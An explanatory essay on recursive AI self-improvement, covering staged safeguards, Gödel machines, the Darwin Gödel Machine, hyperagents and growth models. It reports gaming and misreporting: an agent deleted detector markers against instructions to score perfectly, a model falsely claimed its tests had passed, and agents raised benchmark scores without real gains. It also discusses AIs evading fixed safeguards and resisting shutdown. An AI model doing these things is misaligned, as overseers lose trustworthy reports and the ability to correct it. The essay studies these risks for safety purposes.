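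Sotala and Yampolskiy doubt that a reluctance to improve quickly would hold back a very capable system. The system might treat the limit as another obstacle to its other goals, or it might keep the reluctance but make a copy of itself that lacks it. A counter inside the original program would not record what the copy does. But Sotala and Yampolskiy accept that such limits could help to control less sophisticated systems, which are the kind Yudkowsky designed his counter for. He called it a makeshift safeguard and recommended it for any program that recursively improves itself, because adding it takes so little effort.

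### Keeping the judge apart from the search

Lenat stopped Eurisko from tampering with its safeguards by putting a small part of the program out of its reach. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who works on the OpenCog project, developed a whole design along these lines. He called it GOLEM, for goal-oriented learning meta-architecture, and meant it as a frame that could go around many kinds of AI system. In *GOLEM*, Goertzel (2014) argued informally that a system inside this frame might keep its initial goals while becoming radically more intelligent. His blog post *Chinese Parent Theorem* (Goertzel, 2010) lists the parts of what appears to be an early version.

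Suppose the system plans delivery rounds. Its Searcher looks for new planning programs. For each candidate, the Predictor estimates the probability of each outcome if the system runs it, and a Goal Evaluator outside the system scores each outcome. A fixed Metaprogram multiplies each score by its probability, adds up the results and installs the candidate with the highest total. A candidate with a 90% chance of delivering every parcel (a score of 1) and a 10% chance of delivering half of them (0.5) would get 0.95. One with shorter rounds, a 60% chance of delivering every parcel and a 40% chance of delivering half would get 0.8.

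The system can also replace its Searcher and its Predictor. A hard-wired Tester checks how well each new Predictor would have done on past records, and the Metaprogram evaluates a new Searcher by the programs it finds. The Tester, the Metaprogram and the Goal Evaluator do not change. Keeping this arrangement is part of the goal, so a program likely to dismantle it should score badly.

The post's title comes from a Chinese friend of Goertzel's, who said that a self-modifying AI needs a traditional Chinese parent to watch it from outside and keep reminding it of its original goals. Goertzel thought one could probably prove that the system would keep its architecture as it improved, as long as the Goal Evaluator worked correctly and nobody interfered with the hardware. He had worked out part of a proof but did not publish one.

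No person approves each change here, so an error would come from the parts that approve changes automatically. The Predictor seems especially likely to be the source, because a Searcher does well if it finds programs that the Predictor rates highly. Over many rounds, the system will tend to keep Searchers that find programs the Predictor overrates. The Tester may not catch this, because it checks the Predictor against past records, and a very new kind of program may lead to situations that those records do not contain. The system could then install one bad program after another even though all its fixed parts work as designed.

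Goertzel thought the hard problem was the Goal Evaluator, which has to preserve the spirit of the original goals as the world changes. If the evaluator were another system of the same kind, it would need its own evaluator, which he called the Chinese grandparent. The series would have to end somewhere, perhaps with a person or hard-wired code.

Holding some parts fixed also makes a system less flexible. According to *Approaches and Assumptions of Self-Programming*, an editorial on programs that write their own code, more levels of self-programming make a system more flexible but also less stable and harder to analyse. Goertzel accepted this loss of flexibility in 2010, arguing that GOLEM's fixed parts were basic enough to leave a lot of freedom.

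Goertzel has since changed his mind about fixed parts. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), he expects that at human level and beyond, a system's adaptable parts will often find ways around its fixed ones. The system could also ask, bribe or bargain with people to change what it cannot change itself. He now prefers to give a system "metagoals", which are goals about how its goals may change.

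One kind of metagoal steers the system towards stable goals. It relies on the contraction mapping theorem, which applies if each round of self-modification reduces the distance in goals and behaviour between any two possible versions of the system by at least a fixed proportion. Repeated rounds then lead to a single stable state. If each round reduces the distance by at least 10%, the total drift is at most ten times the size of the first change.

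The theorem guarantees that the system's goals will settle, but if its first changes were bad, the goals could settle far from what people wanted, which is the outcome Yudkowsky feared. Goertzel's other kind of metagoal lets the goals keep changing at a moderate pace, so people would at least have time to notice the changes. He only sketches his proofs and does not expect absolute guarantees.

### Growing up under supervision

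Another approach treats an early machine somewhat like a child. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that Goertzel and Stephan Bugaj suggested how an AI system might go through the stages of human moral development. Their example was Novamente, a proprietary version of OpenCog. In such a scheme, full self-modification would naturally come last, once the system had shown mature moral reasoning.

Children can't rewire their own brains, but a program might write excellent code while its moral reasoning was still at the level of a small child's. Its builders would then need a way to keep it from using that skill on itself. It is also unclear how they would know when it was ready. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that a machine may behave well in tests for reasons unlike a person's, and then do something very unexpected when circumstances change. Promotion to the last stage is a large change of circumstances.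 If the teachers promoted the machine by mistake, they would give it the power to rewrite itself just as their tests stopped predicting its behaviour.

Bas Steunebrink, Kristinn Thórisson and Jürgen Schmidhuber also wanted to raise an AI by teaching, but their 2016 proposal, experience-based AI, would let it modify itself from the beginning. Steunebrink gave five rules for each change in slides from January 2017, which have the same title as the 2013 paper on this line of work, *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*. A change should start out as tentative and earn its rating over time, as in the 2013 system. It should also be small, add to what is there instead of overwriting it, and be reversible.

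A delivery planner built this way might add a rule that allows ten extra minutes for blocks of flats. The system raises the rule's rating if rounds that use it finish on time, and drops the rule if they don't.

Steunebrink presented the slides at a conference that discussed draft principles for AI. One draft would have required any AI that modifies its own algorithms to retain "verifiable safety of the full new system". He called this approach "wrong and unsafe", because what matters is that the AI understands how a chain of events can end in a breach of its ethical constraints. He wanted teachers to develop that understanding and test it many times under pressure. Omohundro had taken nearly the opposite view in 2015. He granted that an AI that learned human morality from rewards might be safe, but could not see how anyone could be sure enough of this to use it responsibly.

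A few late parcels are tolerable, but Omohundro's doubt matters more when the fault is in the system's values. A rule that does harm only in a rare emergency will have a good rating until the emergency comes, and by then many later rules may depend on it.

The slides also include a much larger step that nobody can reverse. Steunebrink thinks that once an AI is much more powerful than people, only the AI can control itself. The teachers must therefore finish, and the AI's ethical values must be stable, before the "deadline of control", the point at which the AI could stop somebody from pressing the off switch, by force or by persuasion. If the teachers wrongly believe the values are stable by then, the AI may still be able to undo its changes, but people can no longer make it do so. The teachers also may not know when the deadline is, because an AI's persuasiveness is hard to measure before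 it tries to persuade someone.

### Raising human intelligence between rounds

Cortese (2014) argues that the danger lies in one agent being far more intelligent than the others around it. His paper, *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion*, presented at a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), proposes that a seed AI improve in increments. After each increment, the AI would devise a test to compare its intelligence with that of people, then find ways to raise human intelligence until the two were roughly equal. Only then could it begin the next increment.

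Cortese recognises that the AI could modify itself more easily than a person could. It can change itself by rewriting a file, while changing a person requires a plan for the brain and a physical means of carrying it out. Rapid changes might also break the continuity of a person's experience, a concern an AI would have no particular reason to share. He therefore proposes gradual mind uploading, in which computer simulations replace parts of the brain one at a time until people become as easy to modify as software.

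He also claims that the scheme doesn't need an AI whose goals stay stable through repeated self-improvement. This seems wrong, because the AI has to keep treating human enhancement as a necessary step in every round, and that is itself a goal that can drift. If it does, the AI will go on improving itself without enhancing the humans.

Another problem is that the AI both sets the test and prepares people to pass it. If the test were flawed, the AI could outpace people while everyone believed they were keeping up. By the time the AI was wrongly given permission, it could also have irreversibly altered a great many brains, a kind of damage that the other schemes don't risk in an ordinary step. Sotala and Yampolskiy doubt uploading for other reasons. They think that AIs would probably outpace uploaded people eventually, and that competition between uploads could push human minds in dangerous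 directions, though they allow that uploading might give people some extra time.

### How well the limits would hold

The schemes limit quite different things, and their weak points differ accordingly.

| Scheme | What is limited | Test for the next step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-AI scaffolding | Hardware, resources and kinds of self-improvement | Proof that the next system will keep to its limits | The proof may rest on a false model or the wrong limits |
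| Controlled ascent | Number of unreviewed improvements | Programmers confirm that the AI still looks sound | People cannot examine so many changes closely |
| Developmental stages | Self-modification before moral maturity | Mature moral reasoning | Good answers may have the wrong causes |
| GOLEM | Changes to the parts that judge changes | Highest predicted success at the original goal | Errors in the Predictor or the Goal Evaluator |
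| Experience-based AI | Size and permanence of each change | Good results over time, and tests of ethical understanding | Rare faults keep good ratings, and control may end unnoticed |
| Human enhancement between rounds | The AI's lead over people | Rough equality on an intelligence test | The AI designs both the test and the enhancement |

Some of these weaknesses would matter less if the proposals were combined. A system could make small, reversible changes, as Steunebrink wants, and also pause after a certain number of them for people to review it. Its builders could try to prove only a few simple properties, such as whether it shuts down when told to. Yudkowsky's intermediate design already combines safeguards, with code that takes over if the AI's goals fail to stop it. Two checks help much less if they share a fault, for example if the ratings and the review both rely on the same mistaken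 idea of good behaviour.

Sotala and Yampolskiy make a more general criticism. They expect owners to loosen the limits, because a system that acts freely is more useful than one that waits for approval. Trading programs already make decisions within fractions of a second, too fast for anyone to approve each one. Armed forces plan to move from robot weapons that fire only on a human order to ones that a person merely supervises. Someone who is dying or losing a war might free even a dangerous system if it offered a small chance of rescue. The same pressure could weaken the thresholds and pauses that AI companies set for themselves.

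People may also keep giving formal permission after they have stopped judging whether they should. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe APACHE, an expert system that gives doctors medical advice. As doctors come to trust such a program, they may follow its recommendations routinely and find them hard to challenge. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that officials often follow procedure to the letter so that nobody can blame them for mistakes. A programmer who has pressed Yudkowsky's switch every evening for two years without finding a fault could easily come to press it without judging. Controlled ascent seems more likely to fail this way than through an AI deliberately removing its counter.

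Sotala and Yampolskiy recommend several kinds of limits for systems of modest ability, partly because research teams that would never pay for elaborate safeguards might adopt cheap and simple ones. But one team's limits don't stop another team from building an unsafe system. Limits would solve the whole problem only if every successful project adopted them until somebody had built an AI that was safe without them.

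### What people have built

Most of these schemes were never built. Cortese's would need a way to raise human intelligence on demand, which nobody has. Goertzel and Bugaj used a real system, Novamente, as their example, but their proposal described how such a system could develop. Goertzel described the GOLEM architecture and argued for it, and in 2010 he suggested that OpenCog could supply its first Searcher and Predictor.

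Yudkowsky's counter would take only ordinary programming, but in 2001 his institute had not yet begun to write the AI that the counter was meant for. He wrote that Eurisko's only safeguard was that a takeoff turned out to be impossible, and he was disturbed that, as far as he knew, nobody had ever considered the program a risk.

In 2015, Omohundro counted more than a hundred systems for formal verification, which engineers had used on hardware, cryptographic protocols, compilers and operating systems. Intel adopted such methods after a fault in the division circuit of its Pentium chip cost it $475 million. Omohundro was also developing his own programming and specification languages. These are tools for building S1, but he still described the world's computing infrastructure as "woefully buggy".

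Experience-based AI got furthest, since Steunebrink could cite a working implementation, the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture (AERA). AERA shows that a program can modify itself in this way without proofs. But there is no sign that it came close to the deadline of control, so it is still unknown whether teaching could make an AI's values stable in time.

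## The argument for letting a machine rewrite itself from the start

Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of the three researchers who proposed experience-based AI, had earlier described a machine that needs no design phase. The program in *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) may rewrite any part of itself from the moment it starts, as long as it first proves that the rewrite is useful. He objected that ordinary learning algorithms cannot change their own method of learning, so people have to invent every better method and prove its worth. He wanted the machine to take over that work.

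One reason to let a machine rewrite itself from the start is that people are slow. They still haven't completed Solomonoff's general theory of problem solving, so a machine that had to wait for it could not have begun to improve itself.

A fixed design also limits what a machine can learn. Suppose a program plans delivery rounds by swapping two neighbouring stops and checking whether the round gets shorter, and it can change the rounds but not this search method. It will never find an improvement that requires moving a whole district from one van to another. Its builders could add a second program to improve the search method, but that program would itself be fixed, and so would a third added to improve the second. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use this regress in *Hyperagents* to argue for a single program that can edit all of itself, including the part that does the editing.

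Defenders can also answer the worry about faults. Checking every change against a rule could keep bad designs from taking hold, as a design phase is meant to do. The checks would continue after a design phase had ended, though how well they work depends on the rule.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's rule is mathematical proof. He named the machine after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed formal statements that refer to themselves.

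The machine begins with two programs that run together. The first does the machine's job, such as planning delivery rounds, and can be any existing method, even a poor one. The second searches for proofs about the machine. The builders supply axioms, statements the proofs may take for granted. The axioms describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory, what rewards and penalties follow from events, what people know about the machine's surroundings, and the rules of arithmetic and probability. They also include the complete starting code. A program can contain such a description of itself, just as some programs can print their own text.

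The axioms also define a utility function, a formula that scores how well the machine is doing. In Schmidhuber's main example, it is the expected total reward from the present until the end of the machine's lifetime. Searching for proofs uses up part of that lifetime, so a long search counts against the score.

The proof search works like Solomonoff's search for programs and takes the same time, roughly *t*/*p*, but its candidates are short programs that write proofs. These programs can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, adding an observed fact about the machine's own memory, or applying a rule of logic, so they can't write an invalid proof.

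Each attempt also includes new code that might replace the current code. The searcher must prove that switching to the new code now has higher utility than keeping the current code. When it finds such a proof, it hands control to the new code, which may overwrite nearly everything, including the searcher.

This comparison is demanding because keeping the current code means continuing to search for something better. Suppose the planner finds new code that would save 2% of fuel. It can also show that another hour of searching would probably turn up code that saves 10%, and that installing the first would delay the second by years. It can't prove that switching now is better, so it waits. Schmidhuber concludes that every change the machine makes is "globally optimal", meaning that the machine does better by switching now than by waiting for an alternative. This holds only relative to the machine's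 axioms, utility function and initial search method.

The utility function covers the machine's whole remaining life, so a proof that one change is useful has to account for all the later changes that the new code would make. This is Schmidhuber's answer to the fear that a good first change might lead to a destructive second one. Yudkowsky also wanted a guarantee before the first change, but he expected it to come from people who understood the design deeply, whereas Schmidhuber's machine has to find it itself.

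The machine may change almost anything about itself. It might prove that part of its proof searcher could run twice as fast, and install the faster version. It might add theorems it has proved to its axioms. If it had 100 years to live and a hard problem to solve, it might spend 10 of them building faster hardware. It might delete the proof searcher if the way to get the most reward were to press the same button forever. It may replace its own goals, but only if it proves that the new goals are better according to the old ones. This condition stops it from adopting a bogus utility function that gives huge rewards for nothing.

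### Why nobody has built one

Nobody has built a full Gödel machine, mainly because it is so hard to prove that a change will be useful. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a programming assistant with an extra tool for running tests. Whether this seemingly useful tool helps depends on how developers trained the underlying language model and on the assistant's tasks, and nobody knows how to write axioms that would settle the question.

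Schmidhuber allowed for uncertainty. The axioms can contain probabilities, and the machine only has to prove which of two options has the higher expected utility, without calculating either. In one of his examples, a machine has an empty fridge at 8 pm and the shops close at 8:30. It could prove that it should set out at once and work out the details of the route later. But someone would still have to supply axioms about the fridge and the shops that were accurate enough for such a proof.

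Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must miss some changes that would help. Limits on time and memory probably matter much more. Schmidhuber criticises earlier universal methods for slowdowns by a constant factor that typically exceeds 10¹⁰⁰⁰. A Gödel machine could in principle remove such slowdowns from its own code, but its original, unimproved proof searcher has to find the first useful proof.

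Schmidhuber replied that people face the same limits, because if no proof exists that a change is useful, "humans cannot do much either". This is unconvincing, because people often make useful changes without proof, by trying them and keeping what works. Schmidhuber himself had built programs that did this in the 1990s. His success-story algorithm let a program modify itself, and periodically undid modifications unless the program's rate of reward had risen since it made them. He considered the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory.

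### From proof to testing

The Darwin Gödel Machine also relies on trial. It starts from one coding agent, a language model inside a short program, called the harness, that lets it run commands and edit files. The agent rewrites the harness, but the model stays the same. In the main experiment the model was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The starting harness was deliberately simple, and its editing tool could only replace whole files.

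The system keeps its working agents in an archive and picks one or more as parents in each round. It favours agents with high scores, and also those with few offspring so that one early success doesn't crowd out everything else. Under Zhang and colleagues' formula, before either has offspring, an agent that solves half its tasks is about ten times as likely to become a parent as one that solves a fifth of them. Once the better agent has ten working offspring and the other still has none, their chances are about equal.

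The parent then makes a modified copy of itself. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task that the parent failed, and proposes one general improvement, which the parent writes into the copy. In the experiment on SWE-bench, a set of real faults in open-source software, the system first tests each copy on 10 tasks. It tests copies that can still edit code on 50 more, and those among the best so far on another 140. A copy enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. Only 51.3% of the copies in the SWE-bench experiment could still edit code.

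The system alternates between searching for designs and modifying itself. It tests each new design in a copy, but the copy may then write the next version without human approval.

After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench. In a second experiment, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages. The changes were ordinary engineering improvements. One agent gave itself a tool that replaces a single passage instead of a whole file. Others made several attempts at each task and had a model choose the best. The final agent roughly matched the best open-source agent whose SWE-bench results the benchmark's team had reproduced, but it fell short of the best proprietary agents.

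### How much self-modification contributed

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with one feature removed or changed. The Polyglot scores here come from a sample of 50 tasks, so they differ from those for the full benchmark.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
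| Best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Only the latest working agent survives | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row matters most to the argument because the agent that does the modifying never improves in that version. It still gained 19 of the full system's 30 points on SWE-bench, and 14 of its 24 on Polyglot, so most of the improvement didn't need recursion. The rest may have, since this version's gains tapered off quickly, as one would expect if an unchanging agent can find only so many improvements. But the full system also cost about $22,000 to run on SWE-bench, against about $10,000 for this version, so some of its lead may come from extra computation. Luck is a less likely explanation, at least on Polyglot, where three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

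The system in the last row is the closest to a machine that overwrites itself, and it barely improved. One bad change made the next change harder to get right, and the system had no older version to return to. The full system twice went through an agent that scored lower than its parent and still reached a better one later. These results favour keeping old versions and testing new ones in copies, but they don't show that anyone needs to finish a design before the machine starts modifying itself.

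Some of the improvements carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the starting agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. On Polyglot, where the agent had evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini doing the tasks, the evolved agent did little better than the starting one after the same swap (36.8% against 35.6%). Zhang and colleagues take both results as signs of generality, but the second gain is too small to support that.

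### A perfect score for the wrong change

The agents ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment with time limits and restricted network access. The sandbox limits the damage a bad agent can do outside it, but doesn't stop the agent from getting a high score.

In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to fix a fault in the language model. After long sessions, it sometimes wrote that it had run tests and that all had passed, when it had run none. To detect this, the researchers had the harness put special markers in the log whenever the model actually used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's ordinary text, it was imitating a tool call. Agents could score up to 2 points in total for avoiding such imitations and for using tools.

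One agent reached a perfect 2.0 after two modifications. Despite an instruction to leave the log's markers alone, it had removed them, so the detector had nothing to find, but the underlying fault remained. Selecting by score would favor this agent over another that scored 1.67 by honest means. The second agent's ancestors had tried remedies such as deleting any claim to have used a tool when no tool had run.

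This is much like Eurisko's heuristic for taking credit, but in a far more capable program. The agents cheated even though the researchers had hidden the detector's code from them, and they cheated this way more often when the code wasn't hidden. The researchers could see what had happened because the system recorded every edit. That supports the defenders' view that people can catch faults along the way, if somebody reads the record and the edits stay readable.

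### Letting the improver change too

Part of the Darwin Gödel Machine's improver is still fixed, because people wrote the step that turns a failed task into a proposed change. This matters less when the tasks are programming, since an agent that gets better at them should also get better at rewriting itself. Getting better at a task such as judging research papers does not make an agent a better programmer, so the fixed step matters more there.

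Zhang and colleagues therefore combined the part that does the tasks and the part that proposes changes into one program that can edit both. They tested this "hyperagent" on predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, and on writing the reward functions that train a simulated four-legged robot. They ran each version five times and reported medians. Over 100 rounds, the share of correct predictions rose from 0% to 71% (95% confidence interval 59% to 75%), and the robot score rose from 0.060 to 0.372. When the program could not edit the part that proposes changes, the results were 0% and 0.213.

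The starting score of 0% exaggerates the gain, because the first agent failed only by giving its answers in the wrong format. A better baseline is a Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to these tasks by hand, which scored 59% and 0.348. The hyperagents, whose improver was editable, did about as well. Their scores were slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

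A further test comes closer to recursive self-improvement. The researchers took improvers that had developed on tasks involving papers and robots, froze them, and had them produce agents for the unfamiliar task of grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Over 50 rounds, the agents' accuracy rose from 0% to 63%, while the original improver typically produced no improvement. Transferring only the improver gave 62%, so nearly all the benefit came from it. Among other things, the hyperagents had built themselves a log of which changes had worked and a memory for lessons from earlier rounds.

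The experienced hyperagents had become better at improving agents, but this didn't clearly make their later progress faster. When the researchers let experienced and fresh hyperagents keep modifying themselves on the grading task for 200 rounds, the experienced ones finished at 64% and the fresh ones at 61%, which is not a significant difference. Experience looks more like a head start than a source of faster improvement. Zhang and colleagues accept that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

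### What the acceptance rule leaves out

An acceptance rule protects only what it measures, even if it requires proof. If a Gödel machine's utility function scored delivery routes only by how few miles were driven, the machine could validly prove that leaving out awkward addresses was an improvement. Its rule about goals makes the problem worse, because the machine would use the faulty utility function to evaluate any correction to that function.

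The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that agents with higher coding scores are better at modifying themselves, but an agent that scores well may have descendants that perform poorly. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a 2025 system described in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), therefore rates each agent by how well all its descendants perform. Agents also usually base each edit on a single failed run, so *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) has them compare several runs first. Both methods should make the search more efficient, but neither helps if the benchmark rewards the wrong thing.

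In an early study reprinted in *SpecBench* (2026), Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues had agents repeatedly optimise code for graphics chips and for algorithm problems. The agents raised the measured score without any gain on the real task in 73.8% of the graphics-chip cases and 46.8% of the algorithm cases.

Defenders can point to a case where self-improvement reduced cheating. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports that the cheating rate fell from 55% to 39% and then to 32% over successive versions of an agent, compared with 39% for an agent that people had designed. The rates were measured on graphics-chip tasks that had played no part in selecting the versions. This is encouraging, but there were only 38 test cases, so the final version cheated in about 12 and the human-designed agent in about 15. Nobody knows which edits caused the drop. The selection process didn't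 measure cheating, so it gives no assurance that the next version will cheat less.

Another reply is to improve the evaluator along with the agents. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) does this, but accepts a new evaluator only after checking it against correct answers that don't depend on any evaluator. This seems sensible where people have such answers, but they mostly don't have them for questions such as whether an agent would hide its mistakes if it could.

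Zitong Yang, who wrote his Stanford doctorate on self-improving AI, told Der Spiegel that "the real gap on the way to autonomous systems is verification" (Schlak, 2026, *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*). He argues that the loop may stop after one round if a system can't tell whether its new version is any good. Jeff Clune, who worked on both the Darwin Gödel Machine and hyperagents and has co-founded a company to build self-improving AI, told the magazine that solutions to all the obstacles exist and need only refinement. The evidence so far fits Yang's view better, since the clearest gains have come on tasks with answers a computer can check.

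### Is the starting program already a design phase?

People did a lot of design work before the Darwin Gödel Machine made its first change. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N*, list the parts that people supplied: the starting agent and its tools, the archive, the rule for choosing parents, the benchmarks, the order of the tests and the sandbox. The language model should be on the list too, and it took a company far more effort than all the rest. On this account, the experiment had a design phase, although it was not described as one.

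Staging requires a sound general design before self-modification begins, and these starting agents didn't have one. The first hyperagent couldn't even put its answers in the right format. Defenders of staging can reply that every program has to start somewhere, but if any starting program counts as a design phase, nobody has ever proposed skipping that phase and there is nothing to dispute. People would also have struggled to pick the good designs just by thinking about them. Li and colleagues point to two agents in the SWE-bench experiment that both tried to give themselves a finer-grained editing tool. One scored 23.3% and the other 40.5% because they implemented it differently.

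This reply works well for the harness but poorly for the model. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that the Gödel machine's idea was not workable until powerful language-model agents arrived, which is roughly the order Solomonoff forecast.

These experiments give much less support to the safety argument for a design phase. Researchers began them once models could edit code well enough, without first having to show that the models were sound. The experiments were safe mostly because the agents ran in a sandbox, had modest ability, and could not edit some parts of the system. In the main hyperagent experiments, Zhang and colleagues kept the choice of parents and the method of evaluation fixed, which they say helps with safety as well as stability. The Darwin Gödel Machine's designers suggest a permanently unmodifiable part that could evaluate the rest and halt it, much like the part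 that Lenat prevented Eurisko from modifying.

But they don't all regard these limits as permanent. Zhang and colleagues hope that later systems will rewrite the scripts that train their own models, and preliminary hyperagent experiments have already let the agents change how the system chooses parents.

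## How strong the feedback is

Whether it is worth delaying a machine's self-improvement while people look for a better design depends partly on how far that self-improvement would otherwise go. The first design shapes the versions that follow, so a fault in it could spread to only a few versions if the gains fade after a few rounds, but to many more if the gains keep growing.

### When the gains add up to a limit

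Suppose a program's first round of self-improvement brings some gain, and each later round brings a fixed fraction *g* of the gain before it. The second gain is *g* times the first, the third is *g*² times the first, and so on. If *g* is below 1, the total gain never exceeds 1/(1−*g*) times the first gain, however many rounds the program runs.

| *g* | Total, as a multiple of the first gain | Rounds needed for 90% of the total |
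|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 230 |
| 1 or more | no limit | – |

Yampolskiy's hypothetical compiler, which gained 20% and then 3%, has a *g* of 0.15, so its gains would add up to less than 24%. Every row of the table describes positive feedback, but only the last describes runaway growth.

A loop that fades can still matter a lot. At a *g* of 0.9, the program gains ten times its first gain in total, which could take it beyond what its builders had tested. The total is very sensitive to *g* near the threshold. If researchers measured 0.9 with an error of 0.05 either way, the total could be from about 7 to 20 times the first gain. With an error of 0.1, a runaway would be possible.

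*g* also doesn't determine how long self-improvement takes. A loop with a *g* of 1.1 would take decades to do anything alarming if every round needed a new chip factory. With one round a day, a loop with a *g* of only 0.9 would deliver most of its effect in about three weeks, which may be less time than people need to review the first change.

### Solomonoff's infinity point

Solomonoff put a small growth model behind the last of his 1985 milestones. In it, *c* is the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines together, and *x* is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start. *R* is the yearly spending on artificial scientists. The community grows by whatever that money buys:

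d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*

Computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the size of the community:

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*

Solomonoff believed that human scientists alone halved the cost of computing every four years, so he set *A* to (ln 2)/4, or 0.1733. If the community doubled in size, the cost would halve every two years.

The two equations combine into one. The equation for prices can be rewritten as d*x*/d*t* = *Acx*. Multiply both sides by *R*, replace *Rx* on the right with d*c*/d*t*, and it becomes *R* d*x*/d*t* = *Ac* d*c*/d*t*. Integrating from the start, where *c* and *x* are both 1, gives *R*(*x* − 1) = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2. Since *Rx* is the growth rate of *c*,

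d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*

At first the community grows only at the rate *R*. Later the *c*² term dominates, and each doubling of *c* takes about half as long as the one before. When the community is ten times its original size, the next doubling takes about seven months and the one after that three and a half. These times form a series like the one above with a *g* of 0.5, so infinitely many doublings fit into about 14 months, and *c* becomes infinite at a definite date.

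Solomonoff gave the time from the start to infinity as 4.62 years for an *R* of 1, 11.11 years for 0.1 and 21.51 years for 0.01. Direct integration gives about 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4 years, so his figures are slightly too high, but the difference is too small to matter. Cutting the spending a hundredfold, from an *R* of 1 to 0.01, makes the wait less than five times as long.

To put dates on this, he guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines would have cost $100 billion that year, but only $100 million in 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on makes *R* 0.1, which puts the infinity point in about 2036. In an afterthought, he said the hardware for each brain might cost 3 to 10 times more than he had guessed. He also thought he might have overestimated the size of machine needed by at least as much, because the parts of one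 large machine would share ideas far better than people can.

Solomonoff did not expect a real infinity. He noted that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down, and claimed only that the community would probably grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. But even this forecast requires the equations to hold for nearly all of that time, because in the model *c* passes 100 only about six weeks before it becomes infinite.

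The infinity comes from the equation for prices, which assumes that the speed of improvement depends on the number of scientists and not on how much they have already achieved. Halving the price for the fiftieth time therefore takes no more work than halving it the first time. Solomonoff saw this weakness. Past progress had needed radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and for those not yet discovered he had only "a faith based on performance of the past".

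Solomonoff's conclusion that *c* becomes infinite at a definite date holds even with considerable diminishing returns, though not unlimited ones. Suppose the work required for a halving grows in proportion to *x* raised to some power *b*. Once *c* is large, it grows at a rate proportional to *c* raised to the power 2/(1+*b*). If *b* is below 1, *c* still becomes infinite at a definite date, but later. If *b* is exactly 1, each halving takes twice as much work as the last, and the community grows exponentially, like money at compound interest. If *b* is above 1, growth is slower than exponential.

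His loop also depends on hardware. Artificial scientists make computing cheaper, so money buys more of them. The equations include no delay between designing a better chip and having it. That is harmless when prices halve every four years, but by the time *c* reaches 100 they halve every two weeks, and a chip factory takes years to build. The time needed to build factories would slow this loop long before the infinity point.

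### A loop through software alone

Software can improve without new factories. Suppose a company has a fixed stock of chips, all running AI researchers. If the researchers make the software twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many researchers, all working on the next improvement.

Whether this loop speeds up depends on the returns to research. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles when *E*, the total research effort to date, doubles. Efficiency is then proportional to *E* raised to the power *r*. With a fixed stock of chips, the company adds effort at a rate proportional to efficiency, so d*E*/d*t* is also proportional to *E* raised to the power *r*. Each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last if *r* is above 1, and more time if *r* is below 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

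| *r* | Months for each of the first four doublings | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6, 12, 24, 48 | Growth keeps slowing but never stops |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | Steady exponential growth |
| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 | Infinite after about 20 months |

The same condition applies to Solomonoff's loop, where *r* is 1/*b*. His original equation sets *b* to zero, which amounts to assuming infinite returns to research.

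Researchers also need chips for experiments. If research effort depended equally on the number of researchers and on a fixed supply of chips, doubling the researchers would raise effort by only about 41%. The loop would then accelerate only with an *r* above 2, and would slow down with an *r* of 1.5. Better software may ease the shortage, because it lets the same chips run more experiments of a given size. It helps less if the important discoveries need the largest experiments.

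Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss this kind of question in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The paper they present models how AI may speed up AI research and whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain the acceleration. Models like this can help researchers decide what to measure, but they can't supply the value of *r*, which could easily differ between kinds of research and fall as the easier discoveries run out.

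### Reasons to expect the gains to fade

Hall describes sceptics who spoke of a "bootstrap fallacy" after fifty years of failed attempts. They were in effect saying that *g* is always below 1. Results from the Darwin Gödel Machine allow a very rough estimate of *g* for a modern system. On SWE-bench, letting its improver change multiplied the gain by about 1.6, which corresponds to a *g* of 0.37. The Polyglot scores give 0.42. Both estimates are probably too high because the full system used more computation. But the language model inside it never changed, so the experiment left out what may be the strongest part of the loop.

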